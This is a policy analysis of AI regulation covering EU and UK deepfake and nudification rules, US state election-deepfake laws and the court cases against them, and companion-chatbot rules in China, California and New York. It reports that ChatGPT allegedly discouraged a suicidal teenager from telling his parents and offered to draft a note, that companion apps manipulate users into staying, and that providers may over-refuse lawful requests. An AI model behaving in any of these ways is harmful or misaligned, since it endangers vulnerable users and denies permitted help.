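Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the prohibition, argues that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image, whereas the EU is now "stopping it at source" (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones.

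Evidence from the ban's first day gives the doubters some support. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU. But one day is too short to judge a law, and the European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

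Even strict enforcement of the DSA could not have achieved what the new prohibition does. The DSA's duty to reduce risks to society applies only to very large platforms and search engines, and a nudification site with a few hundred thousand European visitors a month is far too small to qualify. Vergnolle's argument is stronger for X, because the DSA, unlike the new prohibition, already applied when Grok posted the pictures.

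### General-purpose models

An image generator that can edit holiday photographs, design adverts and also remove clothes is much harder to classify than a site that advertises "undress anyone". A ban on every model capable of making an intimate deepfake would cover most powerful image models, including open-weight ones. A company could avoid a narrower ban on specialised tools by offering the same function within a general product.

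British law leans towards the narrower approach. The government says the offence on child abuse models will criminalise only people who optimise a model to make child abuse images, not ordinary AI developers. If the nudification offence likewise covers only tools designed for nudification, as Clyde & Co's description suggests, Grok would probably fall outside it. Its provider would then be liable under the Online Safety Act, if at all.

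The EU's test is better suited to a case like Grok. After January 2026 no provider could call this kind of misuse unforeseeable, and the Reuters tests showed that people could reproduce it with simple prompts. The remaining question is whether the safeguards are good enough. Kitson's examples include safe prompt design and abuse detection, but the Commission is still consulting on detailed guidelines. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, five weeks after companies had to start complying, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

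This uncertainty could lead providers to refuse lawful requests. They cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has consented, or whether she is the user. The safest policy is to refuse every request to undress a real person, which also stops an adult performer from editing her own pictures. That restriction seems minor, since few people have a lawful need for such an edit and they can use other software. A nervous provider might also block swimwear adverts or images for breast cancer screening. This would be a real loss, but the law does not require it, because the prohibition concerns realistic images of identifiable people and Cobalt says it does not apply where such content arises incidentally.

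Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The rule can still apply to someone who turns such a model into a public nudification service, but it has little effect on someone who runs one privately, so the bans on making and sharing images remain necessary.

### Testing without breaking the law

The obvious way to test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material is to prompt it to do so. If the model generates the material, the tester has created an illegal image. A developer may therefore have to show that its safeguards work without being allowed to test them directly.

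Developers can lawfully test part of the risk that a model will make sexual images of children by checking separately whether it will make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that can do both may well be able to combine them, so the developer can block one ability or search the training data for abuse images. But these tests give only indirect evidence of whether a filter will stop a determined user.

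Britain's answer is a legal defence for authorised testers. According to the government's factsheet, ministers can permit relevant organisations to possess child abuse image generators for purposes such as testing what the models can do. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. More people may handle dangerous models as a result, which is a good reason to authorise named organisations rather than exempt anyone who claims to be doing research. In the United States, the Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argued in January 2026 that Congress should protect developers who test their models in good faith. Without such protection, the companies most careful to obey the law may do the least testing.

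### Errors in fast removal

The Take It Down Act sets a 48-hour limit because images spread quickly. A picture can reach a victim's school or employer within hours, and removing it a month later does little good. The UK government announced its own 48-hour limit in February 2026, and in September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

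Having to act quickly makes mistakes more likely. A platform often cannot tell from a request whether the picture is fake, whether the person in it consented or whether the sender is that person. The American law also makes removal the cheaper choice. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty of about $53,000 per violation, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid, keeping the image has an expected cost of about $5,300 and removing it costs almost nothing, so a company that cares only about penalties will remove it.

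The Act does not require platforms to let the person who posted an image contest its removal, and it contains no specific penalty for false requests. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation therefore expect people to misuse removal requests to take down lawful pornography, journalism and satire. President Trump added to these fears in March 2025 by telling Congress he would use the law himself.

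Supporters can reply that the duty covers only intimate images, so a political cartoon or an unflattering photograph does not qualify. A request must also include a signature and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. These conditions limit how the duty could plausibly be abused, but they do not help a moderator who has to judge consent from a picture. A right of appeal would help more, because the platform could still take the image down within 48 hours, then restore it if the person who posted it showed that it was lawful. This would not harm a victim with a valid claim, provided the image stayed offline during the appeal.

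Removal also works less well against an image generator than against a person with a single stolen photograph. Platforms can find copies of a known image by comparing digital fingerprints, but each newly generated picture has a different fingerprint. A victim who reports one image might find ten others the next day, each with its own 48-hour limit for removal.

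## US states: election deepfake laws in the courts

Congress has made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes but has passed no equivalent law on deepfakes of political candidates. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the restrictions come from the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, and most had passed theirs in 2024 or later, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that 29 of the 31 have laws in effect. Courts have permanently blocked laws in the other two, California and Hawaii.

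### Three designs

Most of the 31 states allow a campaign to use a deepfake if it discloses the fact, and 28 require a disclaimer. Louisiana, for example, requires one on certain ads that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that imitate a public figure's voice. California's AB 2355, which was not part of the litigation described below, requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

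Maryland, Minnesota and Texas instead ban certain election deepfakes, even those with a disclaimer. Maryland's ban applies all year, while the other two apply only for a set period before an election. Many disclaimer laws also apply only during such a period, typically 60 to 120 days.

The third design imposes a duty on platforms. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some user-reported deepfakes of candidates near an election, and to label others.

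The same fake speech by a candidate could therefore be lawful with a disclaimer in Louisiana but illegal in Maryland, which makes it harder for a national campaign to run one ad everywhere.

### Strict scrutiny and Section 230

States can punish some lies, including defamation and fraud, because courts have long treated these as narrow exceptions to First Amendment protection. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to make falsehood itself an exception. A law that restricts political speech because of its topic or message must therefore usually pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

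Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms a separate defence. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. A state therefore generally cannot punish X for leaving up a fake speech that a user uploaded. Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes, so Section 230 did not stop it from imposing the 48-hour removal duty for intimate images.

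### California: one parody, two laws

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X Corp. and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

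California's law on platforms, AB 2655, was the first to be struck down. Judge John Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025, as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The plaintiffs had argued that the law treated platforms as the publishers of their users' posts, and Mendez held that Section 230 overrode it.

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The law applied to altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for authentic. It prohibited showing a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if this was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It also prohibited fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such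 content could sue for damages.

Both sides agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied. Mendez found that the law singled out certain topics and discriminated by viewpoint and speaker. It could prohibit a fake video of a senator taking a bribe but not one of the same senator rescuing a child from a river. It also let candidates post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, but did not let Kohls post deepfakes of them on the same terms.

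California compared AB 2839 to the long-standing First Amendment exceptions for defamation and fraud. Judge Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie and been harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm was reasonably likely. He added that only the person harmed can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let almost anyone sue and so act as a "censorship czar".

Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. But he struck down the law because California had not shown that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, public education or existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, would be inadequate. He also found the law too vague. Kohls's lawyers point out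 that California itself could not say whether the Harris video violated it.

Under the ruling on viewpoint, legislators discriminate if they prohibit only damaging deepfakes. They could prohibit flattering ones too, but the law would then restrict more speech and be harder to defend as narrow.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered in March. The court had not ruled when the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute last updated its account of the case. According to the Institute, the plaintiffs' brief concerns only AB 2655, so California seems to have accepted its defeat on AB 2839. The plaintiffs also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, but the court will not need to decide that question if it agrees with them about Section 230.

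### Minnesota: who is allowed to sue

Minnesota's law, as passed in 2023, made it a crime to distribute a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The distributor also had to know, or have reason to know, that it was a deepfake. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting, and required state and local candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

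Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reshared Musk's post of the Harris video. Neither has yet obtained a ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

Kohls failed because he lacked standing, meaning he could not show that the law threatened him with any real injury. A deepfake under the Minnesota law must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held in *Kohls v. Ellison* (9 February 2026) that videos labelled as parody do not meet this definition, and Kohls had offered no evidence that he posted any without labels. He also argued that the law would deter people from sharing his work. The court found no proof of this, and noted that X users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

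Franson did have standing because her post carried no label. Some viewers had evidently been fooled, including a governor and a US senator. But she waited more than 16 months before asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop enforcement while the case continued. The court found this too long, especially since she had voted for the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but the judges replied that giving guidance was not the court's role.

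The appeals court later refused to rehear the case. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the trial court is now holding it for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X.

X filed its challenge in 2025, relying on both the Constitution and Section 230. In July 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino paused the constitutional claims during the Kohls appeal but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On 2 December she ruled that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim. She reasoned that the law punishes people who knowingly or recklessly spread deepfakes to influence an election, while X had described itself as indifferent to its users' motives, as quoted in law professor Goldman's review of recent cases, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take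 Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* adds that X's lawyer conceded the point about intent in court.

To challenge the law, X would therefore have to show that it might spread deepfakes to sway elections, which few companies would want to claim. X has since amended its complaint. Attorney General Keith Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss this version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

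### Montana: altered flyers

In the Montana case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government used AI to alter photographs of candidates for printed flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under SB 25, a 2025 law that requires disclosures on deepfake campaign material. The state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee to say he was investigating.

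The committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but the court held that this did not end the case. On 16 September Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction. She found that SB 25 restricts speech based on its content and viewpoint. She also found that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but that the law is probably not narrow enough.

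Watters protected only the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to block a policy for everyone. The committee could therefore run the ads it had planned for November, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026), while its opponents still had to follow the law. This unequal treatment is likely to recur because each group that wants the same protection may have to bring its own case.

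| Law | Latest ruling | Main reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Struck down in August 2025 | Section 230 | California has appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Struck down in August 2025 | First Amendment | Permanently blocked |
| Minnesota's ban (Kohls and Franson) | Injunction refused, upheld on appeal in February 2026 | No standing for Kohls, delay by Franson | In force, constitutional question undecided |
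| Minnesota's ban (X Corp.) | Section 230 claim rejected in December 2025 | No standing | In force, state seeks dismissal of X's amended complaint |
| Montana SB 25 | Preliminary injunction in September 2026 | First Amendment | Blocked for the plaintiffs only |

### Whether counterspeech and defamation law are enough

Supporters of the California ruling think the best answer to a deepfake is more speech. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, praises Mendez for relying on existing tools such as X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts. These tools do not require a government official to decide what is true, and they can work within hours, faster than any court.

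California's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment gives this some support, since people still relied on a fake confession after a warning. But the finding is just as much a problem for the 28 states whose laws depend on warnings. Minnesota also tried to show that counterspeech fails, but one of its experts, Professor Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT and cited an article that did not exist. The judge excluded his whole declaration.

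Counterspeech also works only if it reaches misled voters before they cast their ballots. A correction on X does not reach someone who heard the lie in a phone call, and a fake released the night before an election may influence votes before anyone answers it.

Defamation law works best against someone who falsely accuses a candidate of a crime. American politicians must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is usually hard to prove, but someone who generates a fake confession plainly knows that it is fake. However, the case will normally end long after the election, and damages do not change the result.

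Other fakes defame nobody, so no candidate could easily sue over them. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI to manipulate footage of ballot counting in California's June 2026 primary to support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of this kind. Existing law therefore covers fake candidate ads better than fake evidence of election fraud.

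### Satire and the disclaimer

In AB 2839, California tried to protect satire by allowing it with a disclaimer. Mendez held that requiring the disclaimer of satirists was unconstitutional, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Under the law's size rules, the text would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that requiring it "would kill the joke". If satire is exempt without a disclaimer, however, anyone who makes a deceptive clip can call it satire afterwards.

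Minnesota's law has no satire exemption, but the courts reached a similar result through its definition of a deepfake. Goldman notes in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law* that the trial court read the law as not penalising "pure parody or satire". This protects obvious jokes and labelled ones, though a satirist whose work is realistic may still have to label it to be safe. If a reasonable person can tell from the word "parody" that a candidate never said something, a clear "AI-generated" notice might have the same effect, and Minnesota's ban would then work much like a disclaimer law.

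A label on the original video does not protect people who see a copy without it. Kohls labelled his video, but Musk's post did not repeat the label, so many viewers never saw it. A law that applies only to creators would not cover such reposts, but extending it to everyone who reposts a clip could penalize many people who were fooled themselves.

It is less clear whether a short disclaimer on an ordinary campaign ad is constitutional. Courts have long allowed states to require campaigns to disclose who paid for an ad, and they judge such rules by a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. California argued that its disclaimer rule belonged in this category. Mendez disagreed, partly because satirists work in a creative medium, and held that compelled disclosures outside commerce face strict scrutiny anyway. He also cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against a health warning that would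 have covered 20% of an advertisement.

AB 2355 requires a single line at the bottom of a political committee's ad. A disclaimer like that would avoid the size problem and, in most cases, would not spoil a joke. But the Montana law was also a disclosure law, and Watters found it too broad. If appeals courts agree with her, many of the 28 states with disclaimer laws could face similar challenges.

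### What a narrower law could cover

Mendez suggested several laws that might survive. A state could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters. It could prohibit provable lies about when, where and how to vote. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only over unprotected false speech that had harmed them.

Powers Gardner and Cleland would also remove the technology from the definition. They argue that a narrow definition of AI lets a deceiver switch to another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Removing the technology seems right for lies about voting, because a voter sent to the wrong polling station on the wrong day loses their vote whether a person or a machine made the recording.

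The table compares AB 2839 with two of these narrower laws. The entries are probable readings, since no court has tested most of these cases.

| Fake | AB 2839 | Ban on lies about how to vote | Claim by a defamed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice gives the wrong election date | Yes, if it harms a candidate's prospects | Yes | Probably not |
| A candidate appears to admit taking a bribe | Yes | No | Yes |
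| Altered footage seems to show ballot fraud | Yes | No | No |
| A realistic parody has no label | Yes | No | Usually not |
| A candidate appears to perform a heroic rescue | No | No | No |

Together, the two narrower laws would cover the first two fakes without restricting the parody, but they would miss the ballot footage. A state could try to prohibit such footage separately, but a ban on undermining confidence in an election would also threaten people who honestly doubt a count.

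Even a narrow law can be hard to enforce. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls, $6 million. But in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, although he admitted arranging the calls.

### Whether deepfakes have changed votes

The 2024 elections brought less AI deception than experts had expected. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), they had predicted the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They judged that people could have made the deceptive content without AI at little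 extra cost.

Campaigns used AI far more openly in 2026. By 11 October, they and their allies had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reports that Republicans and their allies were behind the surge. AI-generated ads are not necessarily deceptive, so these figures do not measure how many voters saw a deepfake and believed it was real.

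They also do not show whether anyone voted differently. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see a particular fake, which is difficult because campaigns do not distribute their ads at random. Research on ordinary campaigning gives some reason to expect small effects. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections on average changed almost nobody's choice of candidate. But a fake confession could be more powerful than an ordinary ad because it looks like evidence. It could also matter in a very close race, or in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates.

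Mendez found a compelling interest based on evidence that deepfakes can influence voters' behaviour and their trust in elections, without requiring proof that they had changed votes. The weak evidence of actual effects matters more for policy than for this legal question. If a broad ban has uncertain benefits and would clearly harm satire and criticism, the case for first banning only lies about voting is stronger.

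### Who the laws bind

These laws mostly apply to the people who distribute a deepfake, sometimes to the platform that carries it, and seldom to the provider of the model. Minnesota's ban covers someone who spreads a deepfake or agrees to do so, and AB 2839 covered people who republished one. In Montana, the candidates complained about the committee that sent the flyers, and the company whose software put a pride flag in a photograph was not involved in the case.

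This makes some sense, since only the distributor knows how a clip will be used. But it means that a provider that refuses to imitate candidates is usually following its own policy, so a campaign it turns down can look for a more permissive tool or run an open-weight model.

A state that did regulate providers would face different legal arguments, because Section 230 may not cover what a company's own model generates. X would have a strong Section 230 defence for a deepfake that a user uploaded, but a much weaker one for a deepfake that Grok generated and posted in reply. The First Amendment would still apply in both cases.

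### False election media in Europe, Britain and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is closest to the laws of the 28 disclaimer states. Unlike the American election laws, it also binds the provider. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, in force since October 2025, requires ads to show who paid for them. Neither EU law bans an ad just for being false.

In 2010 an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas from Parliament under Britain's 1983 law against false statements about candidates, because he had lied about an opponent in campaign leaflets. Minnesota's penalty of forfeiting office, which Kohls's lawyers call apparently unique, is roughly similar. The British offence applies whatever technology the speaker used, much as Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend. It covers only false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, so it would not cover faked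 footage of a ballot count.

China's ban on "fake and harmful information" does not depend on an election, a candidate's complaint or the speaker's intent. Its ban on content that undermines "social stability" could cover a fake that casts doubt on an official election result, as well as a genuine recording that does the same. In California, Judge Mendez treated a much narrower rule against undermining confidence in elections as viewpoint discrimination.

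## Companion chatbots: China, California and New York

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant and usually remembers the user from one conversation to the next. China, California and New York have all adopted rules on these chatbots since 2025. The rules bind the company that runs the chatbot because a private conversation has no distributor, whereas American election laws mostly bind the people who distribute a deepfake. All three sets of rules mainly address users who become dependent on a chatbot and users who tell it they want to die.

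### The deaths behind the laws

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on the companion service Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. According to court filings and family testimony, ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking his parents' help and offered to draft a suicide note. ArcaMax reported that his parents then campaigned for a stricter state law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

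Research on dependence is less clear. In a four-week trial with about 1,000 people in 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Some users also report benefits. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

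### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies adopted Interim Measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover public services in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

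Article 8 lists what these services may not do. The first item repeats much of the political content that China already bans in generative AI, including incitement to subversion and anything contrary to core socialist values. Other items are more specific to companions. A service may not:

- encourage, glorify or hint at suicide or self-harm, or abuse users verbally
- draw out secrets or personal information
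- give minors content that could lead them to copy dangerous acts, suffer extreme mood swings or pick up bad habits
- indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer
- manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests

Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up, if a user shows signs of dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind the user to watch the time. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop without trying to prolong the conversation. Researchers led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt.

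When a user is in extreme distress, the chatbot must produce calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows that they intend to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to collect users' ages and these contact details at registration.

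Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents receive risk alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending. The rules for older people are much lighter. Providers must guide them in healthy use, warn them prominently of risks and respond promptly to requests for help.

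A provider must submit a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation or for committing a serious one. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order the provider to stop the service.

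### What changed after the draft

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 27 December 2025 required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly proposed suicide. The final text drops this requirement, so a provider can comply with automated help and a message to the emergency contact. This is much cheaper for a small company with no staff on duty at night, but it leaves the software to handle the conversation.

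The draft also banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The final text drops that ban, so a service may legally imitate an older user's late spouse. It also drops a duty to report to the authorities when users presented serious safety risks. The draft prohibited training on any conversation data without separate consent, but the final text limits this prohibition to sensitive personal information.

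The final rules are stricter in other respects. The draft allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent and contained no fines of its own. The final Article 8 also expands the draft's list of political content to include subversion, separatism, core socialist values and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. Some later changes reduced those burdens. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the final version defines its main concepts poorly and uses too crude a test of who is vulnerable. They would add a user's mental state to the test, since a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than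 a healthy 70-year-old.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot.

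An operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

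Earlier versions of SB 243 would have required reminders for all users and banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Neither provision is in the final law. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Newsom thought this could amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots.

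On 10 September 2026, Newsom approved a more detailed alternative named after Adam Raine. "Adam's Law", whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours per day, and long-term memory and push notifications are off. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulated romantic interest, claims to be conscious, excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

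Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the law deletes SB 243's section on minors, apparently from 1 January 2027. If so, California will for six months require neither the three-hour reminder for minors nor a replacement.

### New York

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's. Its text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), requires operators to notify all users, not just minors, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service.

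The law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue. A system must have all three features, and the law exempts products designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. A general-purpose chatbot such as the one Adam Raine used could well fall outside the law.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) has a much broader scope, covering almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits 12 "unsafe" features for minors. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has emotions, present outputs as its personal opinions, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. Read literally, the ban on suggesting that it is a human character would stop a chatbot from playing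 Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson.

Another of the 12 features is the use of personal or health information from an earlier session. If a girl told a chatbot on Monday that she wanted to die, the chatbot might break the law by taking this into account on Tuesday. Adam's Law avoids the problem because its definition of long-term memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue rules on the new law, and a similar exception would be sensible if the statute allows one.

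### Where the texts match and differ

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | All users, every two hours | Known minors, every three hours. From July 2027, children get "periodic" notices and a one-hour session limit by default | All users, at the start and every three hours |
| Suicide protocol | Calm the user, offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, if a child is in imminent danger, also alert a parent or offer a direct link to a helpline | Detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service |
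| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent under 14 | From July 2027, reasonable measures against 14 behaviours | From January 2027, 12 prohibited features and age checks |
| Reporting | Security assessment to the provincial regulator | From July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals. Outside audits of larger companies by 2029 | No regular reports |
| Who can sue or fine | Regulators, up to 200,000 yuan | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, harmed children and their parents, and prosecutors for up to $15,000 per child | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day under the first law and $25,000 per violation under the second |

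Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot from six until ten in the evening. In China she would get reminders at eight and ten, and in New York at six and nine. In California she now gets one at nine, if the operator knows her age. From July 2027, California's default settings would end her session at seven and allow her only one more hour that day.

The three jurisdictions' rules are most alike on emotional manipulation. All three have rules against encouraging suicide and against flattery. China bans flattery only where it leads to dependence, California bans only excessive flattery, and New York bans any flattery of minors. All three also restrict romantic role-play with minors. Most protections in the American laws apply only to minors, while China's bans on manipulation and on fostering dependence also cover adults.

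The clearest difference is that China's Article 8 lists national security and the Party's values alongside suicide and manipulation, while neither American state has an equivalent rule. Under Article 8, a chatbot that sympathizes with a user's complaint about the government could break the same article as one that encourages self-harm. But both American states give people outside the regulator a larger role than China does in enforcing the law or checking compliance, especially California, where injured users can sue.

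### Whether reminders and crisis messages help

There is little direct evidence on the reminders these laws require. The closest parallel may be gambling. In a 2014 study, researchers looked at an online casino's pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. Only about 1% of the sessions that reached the pop-up ended there, but this was nine times as many as had ended at that point before the casino introduced it.

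Another weakness of reminding users that a chatbot is not human is that most already know. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed posts by Replika users in 2022 and found that some felt responsible for the chatbot's needs and emotions even though they knew it was software. Time limits or bans on manipulative goodbyes may therefore be more effective than reminders, because they don't depend on correcting a false belief.

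The evidence on crisis messages is somewhat better. In a randomised trial published in 2019, the peer-support app Koko referred users to crisis services when their posts suggested they were in crisis. Half also received a short automated exchange about what might keep them from seeking help, and they were 23% more likely than the control group to report using a crisis service. The control group got roughly what California and New York require, so the legal minimum seems to leave out a simple improvement.

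Referrals can also fail completely. OpenAI said in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. California's reports will count the referrals operators issue, a measure by which ChatGPT's conversations with Adam would have looked successful. They will not record whether anyone called a helpline or whether the chatbot went on to give harmful answers.

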